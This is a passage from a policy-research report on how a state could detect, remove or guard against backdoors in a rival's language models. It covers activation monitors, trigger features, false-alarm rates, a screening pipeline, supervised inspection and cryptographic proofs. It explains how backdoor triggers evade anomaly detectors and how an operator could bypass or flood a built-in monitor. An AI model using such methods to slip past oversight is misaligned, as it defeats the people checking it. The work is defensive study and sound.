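A few bad examples in the trusted set do limited damage. When 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.979, and at 5% it fell to 0.931. Another version's AUROC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A rival trying to spoil the detector this way would therefore have to get its real trigger into the trusted set many times, and risk exposing it. The two states would still have to agree on the trusted set if the rival ran the model.

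### Triggers that use the model's normal circuits

Anomaly detection assumes that a backdoor makes the model compute differently from usual. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, tested this on Gaperon, a family of language models whose builders planted harmless backdoors during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes a Gaperon model switch from English to French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

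In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of each attention head in turn and measured the effect on the model's output. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, between three and six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Two random sets of ten would usually share none. They conclude that defences that search for abnormal activations may miss such triggers.

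Later work from the same group makes the blind spot look smaller. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the pieces of the phrase. The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to recognize French from the activations label as English. It joins the normal route to French only near the end, and the final layer accounts for about 63% of the effect. A monitor that looked for anything unusual might find the trigger in the middle layers, where one that looked for signs of French would miss it.

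Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger does leave a distinctive trace. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features were active on almost every triggered prompt and almost no others. These features stayed inactive on ordinary requests to translate into French, so they were responding to more than an upcoming switch of language.

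That test used a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues also built dictionaries from text without the trigger, as an inspector would have to. In one middle layer, the best features still detected the trigger fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. (F1 combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) In a later layer, the best French score was 0.17. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify the best features, and an inspector without such prompts wouldn't know which features to watch.

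One way to avoid this problem is to count the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues tried this on their quirky Llama models and got an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as for the Mahalanobis distance.

Removing a feature that detects the trigger may not disable the backdoor. Some features in the attention heads detected the French trigger perfectly, but the model still switched to French after they were removed. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along, cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%.

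### Features that many backdoors share

If different backdoors left the same trace, a defender could learn to recognize it by planting backdoors of its own. Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence of a shared trace. They compared the features of a clean Qwen model with those of backdoored copies and found five that shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors. The three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, withhold help without a password, or produce a threatening phrase. Suppressing one of the five features also weakened several backdoors that had not been used in the search. The attack success rate fell by 96 points for one that made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text.

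Detection worked less well. The researchers trained a classifier on the features of only the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the others. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. The best single feature for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender without triggered examples might not know which feature that was. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes shared mechanisms, but only among backdoors with the same purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

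The Gaperon results and the shared features are compatible. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features belong to a mechanism for switching between modes of behaviour. A model needs such a mechanism anyway, to change languages or decide whether to refuse. A backdoor that uses it would rely on normal circuits and resemble other backdoors. But a detector that monitored the mechanism might raise false alarms whenever a user legitimately asked for a change of behaviour. Comparisons of clean and triggered prompts don't test for this unless the clean prompts include many such requests.

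The Gaperon evidence seems more relevant to a verifying state, even though the behaviour is harmless, because a rival would probably plant its backdoor during the original training, as Gaperon's builders did. Mahmoud and colleagues added their backdoors to finished models, and they needed a clean copy of each model and known triggers to find the features. The features also transferred less well to a backdoor written directly into the weights, where suppressing any one of the five reduced the attack success rate by at most 42 percentage points. The Gaperon results give reason for caution about functional attribution too, since the theory behind it predicts that a backdoor will mostly use weight directions that clean answers don't depend on. All the language backdoors used to test functional attribution came from light fine-tuning of finished models.

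*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) depends even more directly on a clean original. Its monitor subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of the change. It then flags any text that pushes the activations further along one of these directions than any earlier text did. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it caught between 56% and 100% of triggered texts, with false alarms on at most about 1% of clean ones. A rival that trains its model from scratch has no clean original to hand over, and when the researchers applied the method without one, using a model's weights alone, results ranged from perfect to nearly random.

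### One trigger among a million queries

A false-alarm rate of 1% would be as much of a burden here as in the voting defence, producing about 10,000 false alarms for every million queries. Suppose an agency runs a million queries a day through a rival's model, and only one contains a trigger. Even if the detector never misses a trigger, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Most days would probably have no trigger at all, and the reviewers might work for years without seeing one. They would also have to recognize a trigger when one appeared, even though the prompt might look ordinary and the answer might look like a simple mistake.

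To reduce the false alarms to ten a day, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many triggers at that rate. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 9% at one in 100,000. With an AUROC of 0.80, it catches about 13% even at 1%. Real scores may not follow such curves, so the agency would have to measure how many triggers the detector catches at the false-alarm rate it needs.

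Published tests use too few clean prompts to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for the agency. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate using 50 clean prompts, then checks the rate on 50 more. A 5% rate would give the agency 50,000 false alarms a day. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean prompts in their language tests, and a detector with no false alarms on 313 prompts could still have a true rate of nearly 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the agency would need to run about 300,000 clean queries without an alarm.

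A detector can improve with use. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that their monitor's false-alarm rate after n ordinary texts is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions it tracks. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280. After a million ordinary texts, the next million would produce at most about 1,800 false alarms if the mix of texts stayed the same. But after each alarm, the monitor widens its normal range to include the text that set it off. If a reviewer dismissed a real trigger as a false alarm, the same trigger could go undetected the next time.

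Another approach, proposed by Keenan and colleagues, is to use two detectors in turn. An activation-based monitor that needs little compute flags many candidates, and functional attribution then checks them. Functional attribution takes 26 seconds per candidate, so three H100s could check about 10,000 a day. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of them, reviewers would have 100 false alarms a day. However, a trigger that the first monitor misses never reaches the second detector, and backdoor builders already know how to evade this kind of monitor.

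The agency could also skip the reviews and send every flagged query to a weaker model that it trusts. False alarms would then make 1% of its answers somewhat worse, and nobody would have to work out which alarm was real. This makes a 1% false-alarm rate acceptable for many uses, but it doesn't protect against triggers that the detector misses.

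## When the verifying state holds a copy of the model

A verifying state has the most options when it holds a copy of the rival's weights and runs the model on its own machines. It doesn't need a treaty to get a copy, because Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, the gap was 177 days.

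This situation may not last. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which jointly investigated these models. A state would still keep any models it had already downloaded.

### What a copy provides, and what it leaves out

A copy gives the state white-box access and improves the methods that need only queries. The state can run unlimited queries without the rival seeing them, and it can reset the model after each one. The rival also can't replace the copy with a different version.

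The main practical difficulty is the model's size. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 processors, leaving no room for the computation. Full retraining takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the usual method also stores a gradient and some running averages for each one. That comes to 45 terabytes, or the memory of more than 300 H200s. A large state can afford this, and methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory.

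The two House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so the price of training probably doesn't prevent a state from getting a clean model. Someone who strips safeguards can check the result by making a harmful request, but a state that retrains a model to remove an unknown backdoor has no equivalent check.

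Most governments have plenty of clean data for their own tasks. Documents written before the rival started work on the model can't contain a password that the rival made up later, so an old archive is a good source of training data and trusted examples. It offers less protection against a trigger based on a common subject or an existing company's name, because either may well appear in old files.

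The state won't get the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, the state can't search for poisoned examples or repeat the training to get a clean model for comparison, so it can't use monitors that need one.

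Several methods also need a capable model that the state trusts, whether to train as the student in distillation, to judge answers or to handle flagged queries. The United States has such models, so it has less need for a Chinese one. An agency that used Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would give up about three months of progress. A state without a strong model of its own has more to gain from using the rival's model but fewer ways to defend itself.

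| Method | What it needs | Would a state with a copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers at random points | Up to thousands of queries per answer, and a known pattern in the correct answers | The queries, yes. The pattern, only for a few numerical tasks |
| Relearning the model and voting | Many new models, each trained on the suspect model's answers | Not for a large language model |
| Smoothing or hiding words | Tens to thousands of queries per input, and often some fine-tuning | Yes |
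| Fine-pruning and retraining | Weights, clean data, computing power for training | Yes, though clean data that exercise every ability are hard to find |
| Distillation | Prompts, the model's answers, computing power and a starting model for the student | Yes, if it has a suitable model of its own |
| Anomaly detection from activations | Internal activity and trusted examples | Yes |
| Functional attribution | Weights, trusted examples and many slightly altered versions of the model | For small models or a few queries |
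| Comparison with a clean original | The model as it was before the backdoor | No |

### What government evaluators have tested

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for examining foreign models. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks CAISI to assess the risks of using adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

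For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the weights of a leading Chinese model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. This gave them the access needed to prune or retrain the model or monitor its activations. They measured the model's general abilities, its skill at cyberattacks, its willingness to help with dangerous requests and its resistance to hijacking. They report no test for backdoors and no attempt to remove one.

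The hijacking test comes closest. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, then checked whether the model carried them out. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks. CAISI also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood this search longer than the other open models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

A search like this could conceivably find a trigger, but it looks for weaknesses that any outsider could exploit, so it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret password. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and if a nearly correct password has no effect, there is no sign that the search is getting closer.

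The other 2026 evaluations were narrower. CAISI (2026) tested the abilities and running costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skill and the safeguards against it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute examined how well the newer GLM-5.3 writes attack code and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor. None of these evaluations tested whether a model would betray a government. Intelligence agencies may have done such tests in secret, and the House committees' report does have a classified annex.

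CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking bears on how a government should test for backdoors. CAISI found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The language of the prompt acts rather like a trigger here, and a tester who worked only in English would have seen little of the censorship.

The other finding is that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but only matched one about eight months old on CAISI's own set, some of which is not public. This doesn't show that DeepSeek trained for particular benchmarks, since developers naturally report the tests on which their models do well. But a rival that knew which backdoor tests a government used could prepare for them, so the government would be wise to keep some secret.

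A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US should write testing standards for trustworthy models, and lists the presence of backdoors among the things such standards could measure. Testers can measure resistance to known jailbreaks by trying them, but no known test can rule out backdoors in a large language model. A standard could reasonably require a model to pass certain backdoor tests, but passing would not prove that the model is safe. The House committees are more careful, warning that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

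### Screening export applications with a rival's model

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a day for licences to export sensitive equipment, and wants a model to read each one and decide whether a person should review it. The agency has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro but worries that the rival state has arranged for certain applications to pass. The US Department of War and some other American agencies couldn't use the model this way because they bar Chinese models from government systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Other governments may have no such rule.

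If an application averages 2,000 tokens, the model has to read 20 million tokens a day. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens, or about $40 for a day's reading. The agency would instead pay for more than 20 large processors, which cost far more. But 20 million tokens a day is only about 230 a second, which should leave the processors idle most of the time, so extra queries would cost the agency very little.

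A sensible sequence might be this:

1. **Limit the output.** The model sees one application at a time, answers "review" or "pass", and has no memory, tools or network connection. A backdoor can then do nothing except produce the wrong word.
2. **Train a student.** The agency runs the model on 200,000 old applications and trains a smaller model of its own to imitate the one-word answers. Experts label 5,000 of the applications by hand to check both models.
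3. **Use both models.** A person reviews every new application that either model flags.
4. **Hide parts of the text.** For the 1,000 most sensitive applications each day that both models pass, the agency runs the rival's model on 20 more copies. Each copy shows a random quarter of the paragraphs. If the model flags any copy, a person reviews the application.
5. **Watch the activations.** The agency also measures how far the rival model's internal activity is from its activity on the old applications, and has a person check the most unusual 1%.

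The third step ensures that the agency reviews every application the student would have flagged, whatever the rival's model does. A backdoor in the large model can therefore remove the benefit of using it, but can't make the screening less thorough than the student alone, as long as the student hasn't inherited the backdoor. The rival could still make its model flag thousands of harmless applications to overwhelm the reviewers, but the agency would notice that at once.

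The fourth step handles a trigger in one paragraph that distracts the model from a problem in another. Each copy has a 1/4 chance of showing the problem and a 3/4 chance of hiding the trigger, so it does both with probability 3/16. The chance that at least one of 20 copies does so is

1 − (13/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

A majority vote would fail here because most copies hide the problem too. The figure also assumes that the model can recognize the problem with three quarters of the application missing, which won't be true if finding the problem requires comparing several paragraphs.

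### What the sequence costs

Labelling the archive means reading 400 million tokens, which costs about $800 at Moonshot's price. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on the archive once takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. One H200 could do that in less than a day. Hiding paragraphs adds 10 million tokens a day, which raises the load on the rival's model by half.

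The reviewers cost much more. Labelling 5,000 applications by hand takes over 400 hours at five minutes each. If the student wrongly flags 3% of the applications the large model passes, and each partial copy has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the student adds up to 300 reviews a day, the partial copies about 95 and the activation monitor about 100. That is roughly 41 hours of work a day, enough for five or six people. The agency could avoid most of this work by loosening the thresholds, but it would then miss more triggers.

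Functional attribution isn't practical here. It takes 26 seconds per query on an 8-billion-parameter model. If that time grew in proportion to size, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need about two and a half hours of processor time per application, and the agency would need more than 1,000 H100s. The real figure might be much lower, because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

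The sequence also leaves out pruning and retraining the large model. They could be worth adding, but they have worked mainly on much smaller models and against attackers who had not prepared for them. The agency would also have to recheck the model's accuracy afterwards.

The verifying state would have to repeat some of this work for every new version. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days later. An agency that wants to stay within three months of the best closed models can't spend a year inspecting each version.

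### The applications that can still get through

The agency is most vulnerable on applications that the student can't judge. If a shipment looks harmless to any model without expert knowledge of centrifuges, the student will pass it and the agency will have to rely on the rival's model. These are also the applications the agency wanted a stronger model for. A rival could test draft applications on other small models to look for ones the student would pass.

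A trigger can also run through the whole document, such as a writing style or the name of a front company, and hiding paragraphs then does nothing. If the company already appears in the archive, the student may learn from the large model to pass the company's applications. If the company sent 40 of the 200,000 old applications, the hand-labelled sample would include one of them on average, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

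Isolating the computer doesn't keep triggers out, since anyone can submit an application. The backdoor also may not need a fixed trigger. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe "secret loyalties", where a model works out for itself how to serve the attacker in many different situations. They think current models can't do this yet but that models may be able to soon. In the export case, such a model might approve whichever shipments would help the rival's army, including ones the rival never planned for. Limiting the model's answer to a single word would make this harder to exploit but wouldn't prevent it.

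Banerjee and Aarne also judge that all four approaches they recommend, which include testing models and monitoring them in use, are significantly underdeveloped. An agency could reasonably use the sequence above when a wrong "pass" means a lost shipment of machine tools. For nuclear components, it should probably have people read every application.

### Why protection isn't evidence

Suppose that all of this works and the agency gets clean answers. It has learned nothing about whether the rival planted a backdoor. If the state started out thinking there was a 30% chance of one, the rule for updating that estimate is

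odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | backdoor) / P(observation | no backdoor).

A good mitigator makes a backdoored model give essentially the same answers as an honest one. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%.

Runtime detection can provide evidence, but only if the rival uses its trigger. Suppose a rival with a backdoor has a 5% chance of using it against this agency in a given year, and the agency would catch 90% of attempts. The probability of a year without a confirmed trigger is then 95.5% if there is a backdoor and 100% if there isn't, so such a year lowers the state's estimate that the model has a backdoor from 30% to about 29%. Even many quiet years would be poor grounds for trusting the model with something more important, because the rival may be saving the trigger for that use.

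A confirmed trigger would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but not of who planted it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. A government that found this backdoor without knowing its history might have blamed DeepSeek.

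This may not matter for the agency's daily work, because it can get correct decisions about exports without knowing the rival's intentions. But a clean copy provides none of the evidence a state needs to accuse the rival, enforce an agreement against backdoors or decide whether to warn its allies.

The protection also covers only that copy. The House committees point out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Everyone else who uses the original weights is still exposed to any backdoor in them, including another office of the same government that unknowingly runs a renamed version.

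Cleaning the copy doesn't change the model the rival runs, and the two may have differed from the start. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only on its own servers and warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results. The rival may also have stronger models it has never released. A state worried about what a model will do inside a rival's ministries would first have to establish that the ministries run the same model as the public download.

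## When the rival state runs the model

A model that stays on the rival's computers could harm the verifying state in two ways. If the verifying state uses the rival's online service, a backdoor could give it wrong answers. The rival could also use the model in breach of an agreement. For example, both states might have promised that any model skilled in biology will refuse to help design pathogens. The rival's model could refuse in every test but comply when someone in a military laboratory adds a password to the request.

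In the laboratory case, the rival writes the inputs, benefits from the trigger and operates any defence that the two states install, so it has a strong incentive to bypass that defence. It doesn't need a backdoor if it can secretly run a different model. A backdoor becomes useful once the verifying state can check which model is running, because the rival then has to get the forbidden behaviour from a model that passed inspection.

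### Remote queries

With remote access only, the verifying state sends prompts over the internet and gets text back. It can't prune or retrain the model or watch its activations. It can still try methods that need only queries, such as smoothing, correcting answers by querying the model at random points, and distillation from text.

Smoothing and answer correction assume that the model answers each query independently. A rival that runs the service can break that assumption. If the state sends 20 copies of one export application, each with different paragraphs hidden, the rival's server can recognize the overlap, piece together the original and answer "pass" every time. It can also work out which input a set of answer-correcting queries is about. The state could make this harder, but not impossible, by spreading its queries over many accounts.

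The rival can also send an inspector's prompts to a clean model and everyone else's to a different one. Remote tests are therefore weak evidence about the model its ministries use.

### Inspecting the weights at an agreed site

Under supervised inspection, the rival brings its model's weights to a site that both states guard. Inspectors run agreed programs on them, and only agreed results leave the site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest a mutually trusted data centre for tests that require fine-tuning or access to a model's internals. They warn that it may be difficult to confirm that the rival has brought the right model.

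Special hardware could keep each side's secrets from the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how "Confidential Computing" would do this. The rival supplies encrypted weights, the verifying state supplies encrypted tests, and the chip decrypts them only for a program that both have approved. The rival never sees the tests, and if the program outputs only "pass" or "fail", the verifying state can learn little about the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

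This kind of inspection is static detection, because nobody uses a trigger during it. All the limits on static detection apply, and a runtime detector has nothing to detect.

Inspectors could accomplish more by cleaning the model. The two states could prune and retrain it together, record the cleaned weights and agree that the rival will run only those. The rival might have built a backdoor that survives this, and would still have the original weights. But nobody would have to decide whether the model had a backdoor, so neither state would have to accuse the other.

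| Method | Remote queries | Supervised inspection | Built into the rival's deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers, smoothing, hiding words | Only if the server treats each query separately | On test inputs only | Yes, at many times the computing cost |
| Pruning and retraining | No | Yes, if the rival then deploys the cleaned model | No, this comes before deployment |
| Distillation | From text only | Yes, if the rival then deploys the student | No, this comes before deployment |
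| Anomaly detection | No | On test inputs only | Yes |

Only a defence built into the deployment examines the rival's own queries. For it to work, the verifying state needs proof that the rival is running the inspected weights, that every query passes through the defence, and that the rival can't bypass it.

### Proving that the weights haven't changed

The rival can commit to its weights with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If the rival hands over the string at the inspection, any later change to the weights will produce a different string.

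The inspectors can also check the weights piece by piece. The rival cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. A model with 2.8 trillion one-byte weights has 2.8 million one-megabyte blocks and 22 levels of pairing. To prove that a block belongs to the committed model, the rival shows the block and 22 hashes, which total about 700 bytes.

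According to Scher and Thiergart, the problem of confirming that a deployed model matches the inspected one is mostly solved in principle. But a commitment shows only that the weights are the same, so any backdoor present at the inspection would still be there in the deployed model.

The inspectors also have to test the exact version that will run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts models to whole-number arithmetic so that a program can prove their answers. One converted model preferred the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A builder can plant a backdoor that pruning activates, and might be able to plant one that a conversion like this activates.

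### Chips that sign what they run

With hardware attestation, a chip has a secret key that its owner can't read. The chip uses the key to sign a statement of which code and weights it has loaded. If the approved code includes the detector, a valid signature shows that the detector was part of the program the chip loaded.

This depends on a chip the rival physically controls. Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features mixed at best, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart noted that Confidential Computing on Nvidia's H100 worked only with a single processor. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current versions are still typically unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes.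 The largest open Chinese models are about that size.

Each state may also suspect that the other's manufacturers have tampered with the chip itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls mutual trust in chips between rival nations "borderline impossible". Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding a component or changing its layout, and the sabotage would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope. But Baker and colleagues think better designs could overcome these problems, though perhaps only after states replace millions of chips.

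### Re-running a sample of the rival's queries

Cankaya's own proposal avoids chips that both states must trust:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's cables hash all the traffic in and out, and send only the hashes to the verifying state.
2. The rival keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random. The rival must supply the matching traffic to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
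4. Three small clusters in that room repeat the computation. The rival trusts one of them, the verifying state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. A result leaves the room only if all three clusters agree.

Most of the parts already exist, but nobody has built a complete version and tested it against attacks. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, according to Cankaya, who asks experts to point out errors in the draft.

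The clusters must get the same answer as the original run, which ordinary serving software doesn't guarantee. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals, and one changed token can change every token after it. *DiFR* (2025) describes replaying a response with the same random numbers, so that honest replays match closely despite small numerical differences. *Vosti* (2026) presents an inference engine with a formal proof that a request's output depends only on the model and that request's text.

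The larger difficulty is that a rival may need its backdoor only once. If the rival bypasses the defence on m queries and the verifying state re-runs a random share q of all queries, the chance of catching at least one bypass is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

Because three clusters repeat each computation, 10% of the hardware can re-run at most about 3% of the queries. At that rate, the chance of catching a rival is 95% if it cheats 100 times but only 3% if it cheats once.

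Cankaya relies on deterrence here. A rival that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the probability of detection is 3%, the penalty must be more than 33 times the gain. That seems achievable for ordinary cheating in peacetime, but a rival that had saved its backdoor for the first day of a war would hardly care about a penalty for breaking the agreement.

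Keeping the traffic also lets the verifying state examine old queries with detectors that didn't exist when the rival built the model, so the rival can't have trained the model to evade them. Cankaya makes the same point about screening in general. The state may find a trigger months too late to prevent the harm, but the rival can never be sure that an old trigger won't be found.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

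The rival could instead attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how FlashProve performed on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and the recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as running the model. If the rival used 10% extra computing for proofs, it could prove only about one answer in 720.

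Older systems were slower still. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds because the verifier checks only a path through the network. But each of its proofs reveals some of the model's weights, which a rival with a secret model would be unlikely to accept.

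Generating a proof with Solberg's Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of each token, and the server can't choose the random numbers. FlashProve doesn't check these random choices, and Solberg points out that it accepts a reply that has been cut short. A rival could use this to remove a warning at the end. However, FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

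The proof would also have to cover the defence. The Mahalanobis distance should add little work, since for a layer of 5,000 units it takes about 25 million multiplications, less than 0.1% of what a 32-billion-parameter model needs for one token. Smoothing with 20 copies requires 20 proofs, which at FlashProve's rate is about 1,440 times the work of producing an ordinary answer. The rival must not choose the random alterations, since it could keep drawing new ones until its trigger still worked. Functional attribution isn't feasible yet, because the rival would have to prove the results of many slightly altered models.

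The rival operates the model, so it can put text before the user's prompt, and that text could contain the trigger. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover hidden prompts without revealing them and work with unmodified serving software. But in the main test, proving a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and one part of the secrecy proof was unfinished.

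Proofs are more practical for a state that is only a customer. They hold the server to a fixed model, which can't adapt to earlier queries, so smoothing works again. For a one-word answer about a 1,024-token document, proving the answers for 20 altered copies would take about three minutes on one H100, and checking the proofs would take less than six minutes. *Maverick* (2026) reduces the overhead further by having the customer's computer check the server's matrix multiplications, so the server does no extra work. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores only 3.3 gigabytes.

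None of these systems can show that the model is safe. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes data poisoning and the verification of training from what such proofs cover. If a trigger sets off a backdoor, the rival can still give a valid proof that the committed model produced the attacker's answer.

### Going around the defence

Scher and Thiergart say that to control how a state uses a model, the verifying state must know about every running copy, and every copy must have the agreed oversight. They think it may be difficult to verify that a filter on a model's inputs and outputs is running properly when the operator is an adversary. The same difficulty would apply to verifying a backdoor detector.

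The rival had the weights before the inspection, so it may have kept a copy elsewhere. Even a 2.8-trillion-parameter model fits on a few dozen chips. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Running a single hidden copy would fall far below that scale.

The verifying state could check the monitored machines for hidden copies by filling all their unused memory with random data and then demanding random pieces of it back. A machine that also stored a secret model would not have room for all the data. Cankaya lists early experiments with this technique. It cannot detect copies on machines the verifying state doesn't know about.

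A built-in defence is therefore of little use in the pathogen example, where one laboratory needs only one copy. It makes more sense for a service with millions of users, which needs thousands of chips, or for a system that both governments rely on and can watch. Even in these cases, the rival could openly disconnect the defence in a crisis. The verifying state would notice when the hashes stopped arriving, but it couldn't stop the model from giving its next answer without the defence.

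### What the two states would argue about

Anomaly detection needs a trusted set of normal examples, and neither state would want the other to supply it. The rival could put triggers in its set so that the detector treated them as normal. The verifying state's examples might look nothing like the rival's ordinary work and so cause constant false alarms. It would be fairer to draw the set at random from the rival's recorded traffic, inside the sealed room. To make 5% of the set triggers, the rival would then have to use its trigger in about 5% of its queries while traffic was being recorded, which would be hard to hide.

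The two states would also disagree about the alarm threshold. Each false alarm exposes one of the rival's private queries to an investigation, so the rival will want a cap on investigations. But it can abuse a cap by setting off false alarms deliberately. Suppose inspectors may open ten flagged queries a day. On the day it uses the trigger, the rival also sends 100 harmless prompts that are strange enough to be flagged. If the inspectors can't tell the alarms apart, they have about a 10% chance of opening the right query.

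Whether to keep the detector secret is harder to settle. A builder that knows the detector can train the model to evade it, as experiments with activation-based monitors have shown. But a rival won't want to run a secret program on its most sensitive queries, since the program might be copying them. Baker and colleagues discuss this conflict for tests in general. Open tests would be easier for the rival to cheat on, and the program that both sides approve can limit what secret tests do and output.

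If the rival commits to its weights before the verifying state reveals the detector, the rival can't retrain the model to evade it. But the rival still has a private copy of the weights. Once it knows the detector, it can test many triggers on that copy and use only one that the detector misses. To prevent this, the verifying state would need to keep part of the detector secret or hold back new detectors to run on the recorded traffic.

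An alarm would also not prove that the rival had cheated. Cankaya notes that a failed check could come from a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software, and warns that an agreement would collapse if one side treated every fault as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating slowly, starting with a request for clarification before moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some computers or partial penalties.

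If the investigators find a meaningless string that makes the model help design a pathogen, the rival could answer that ordinary models have such weaknesses too, and that its staff found this one by accident or a third party planted it. The states might do better to ban the help itself, whatever makes the model give it. The verifying state would then have to show only that the laboratory asked for help and got it.

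### What the verification proposals cover

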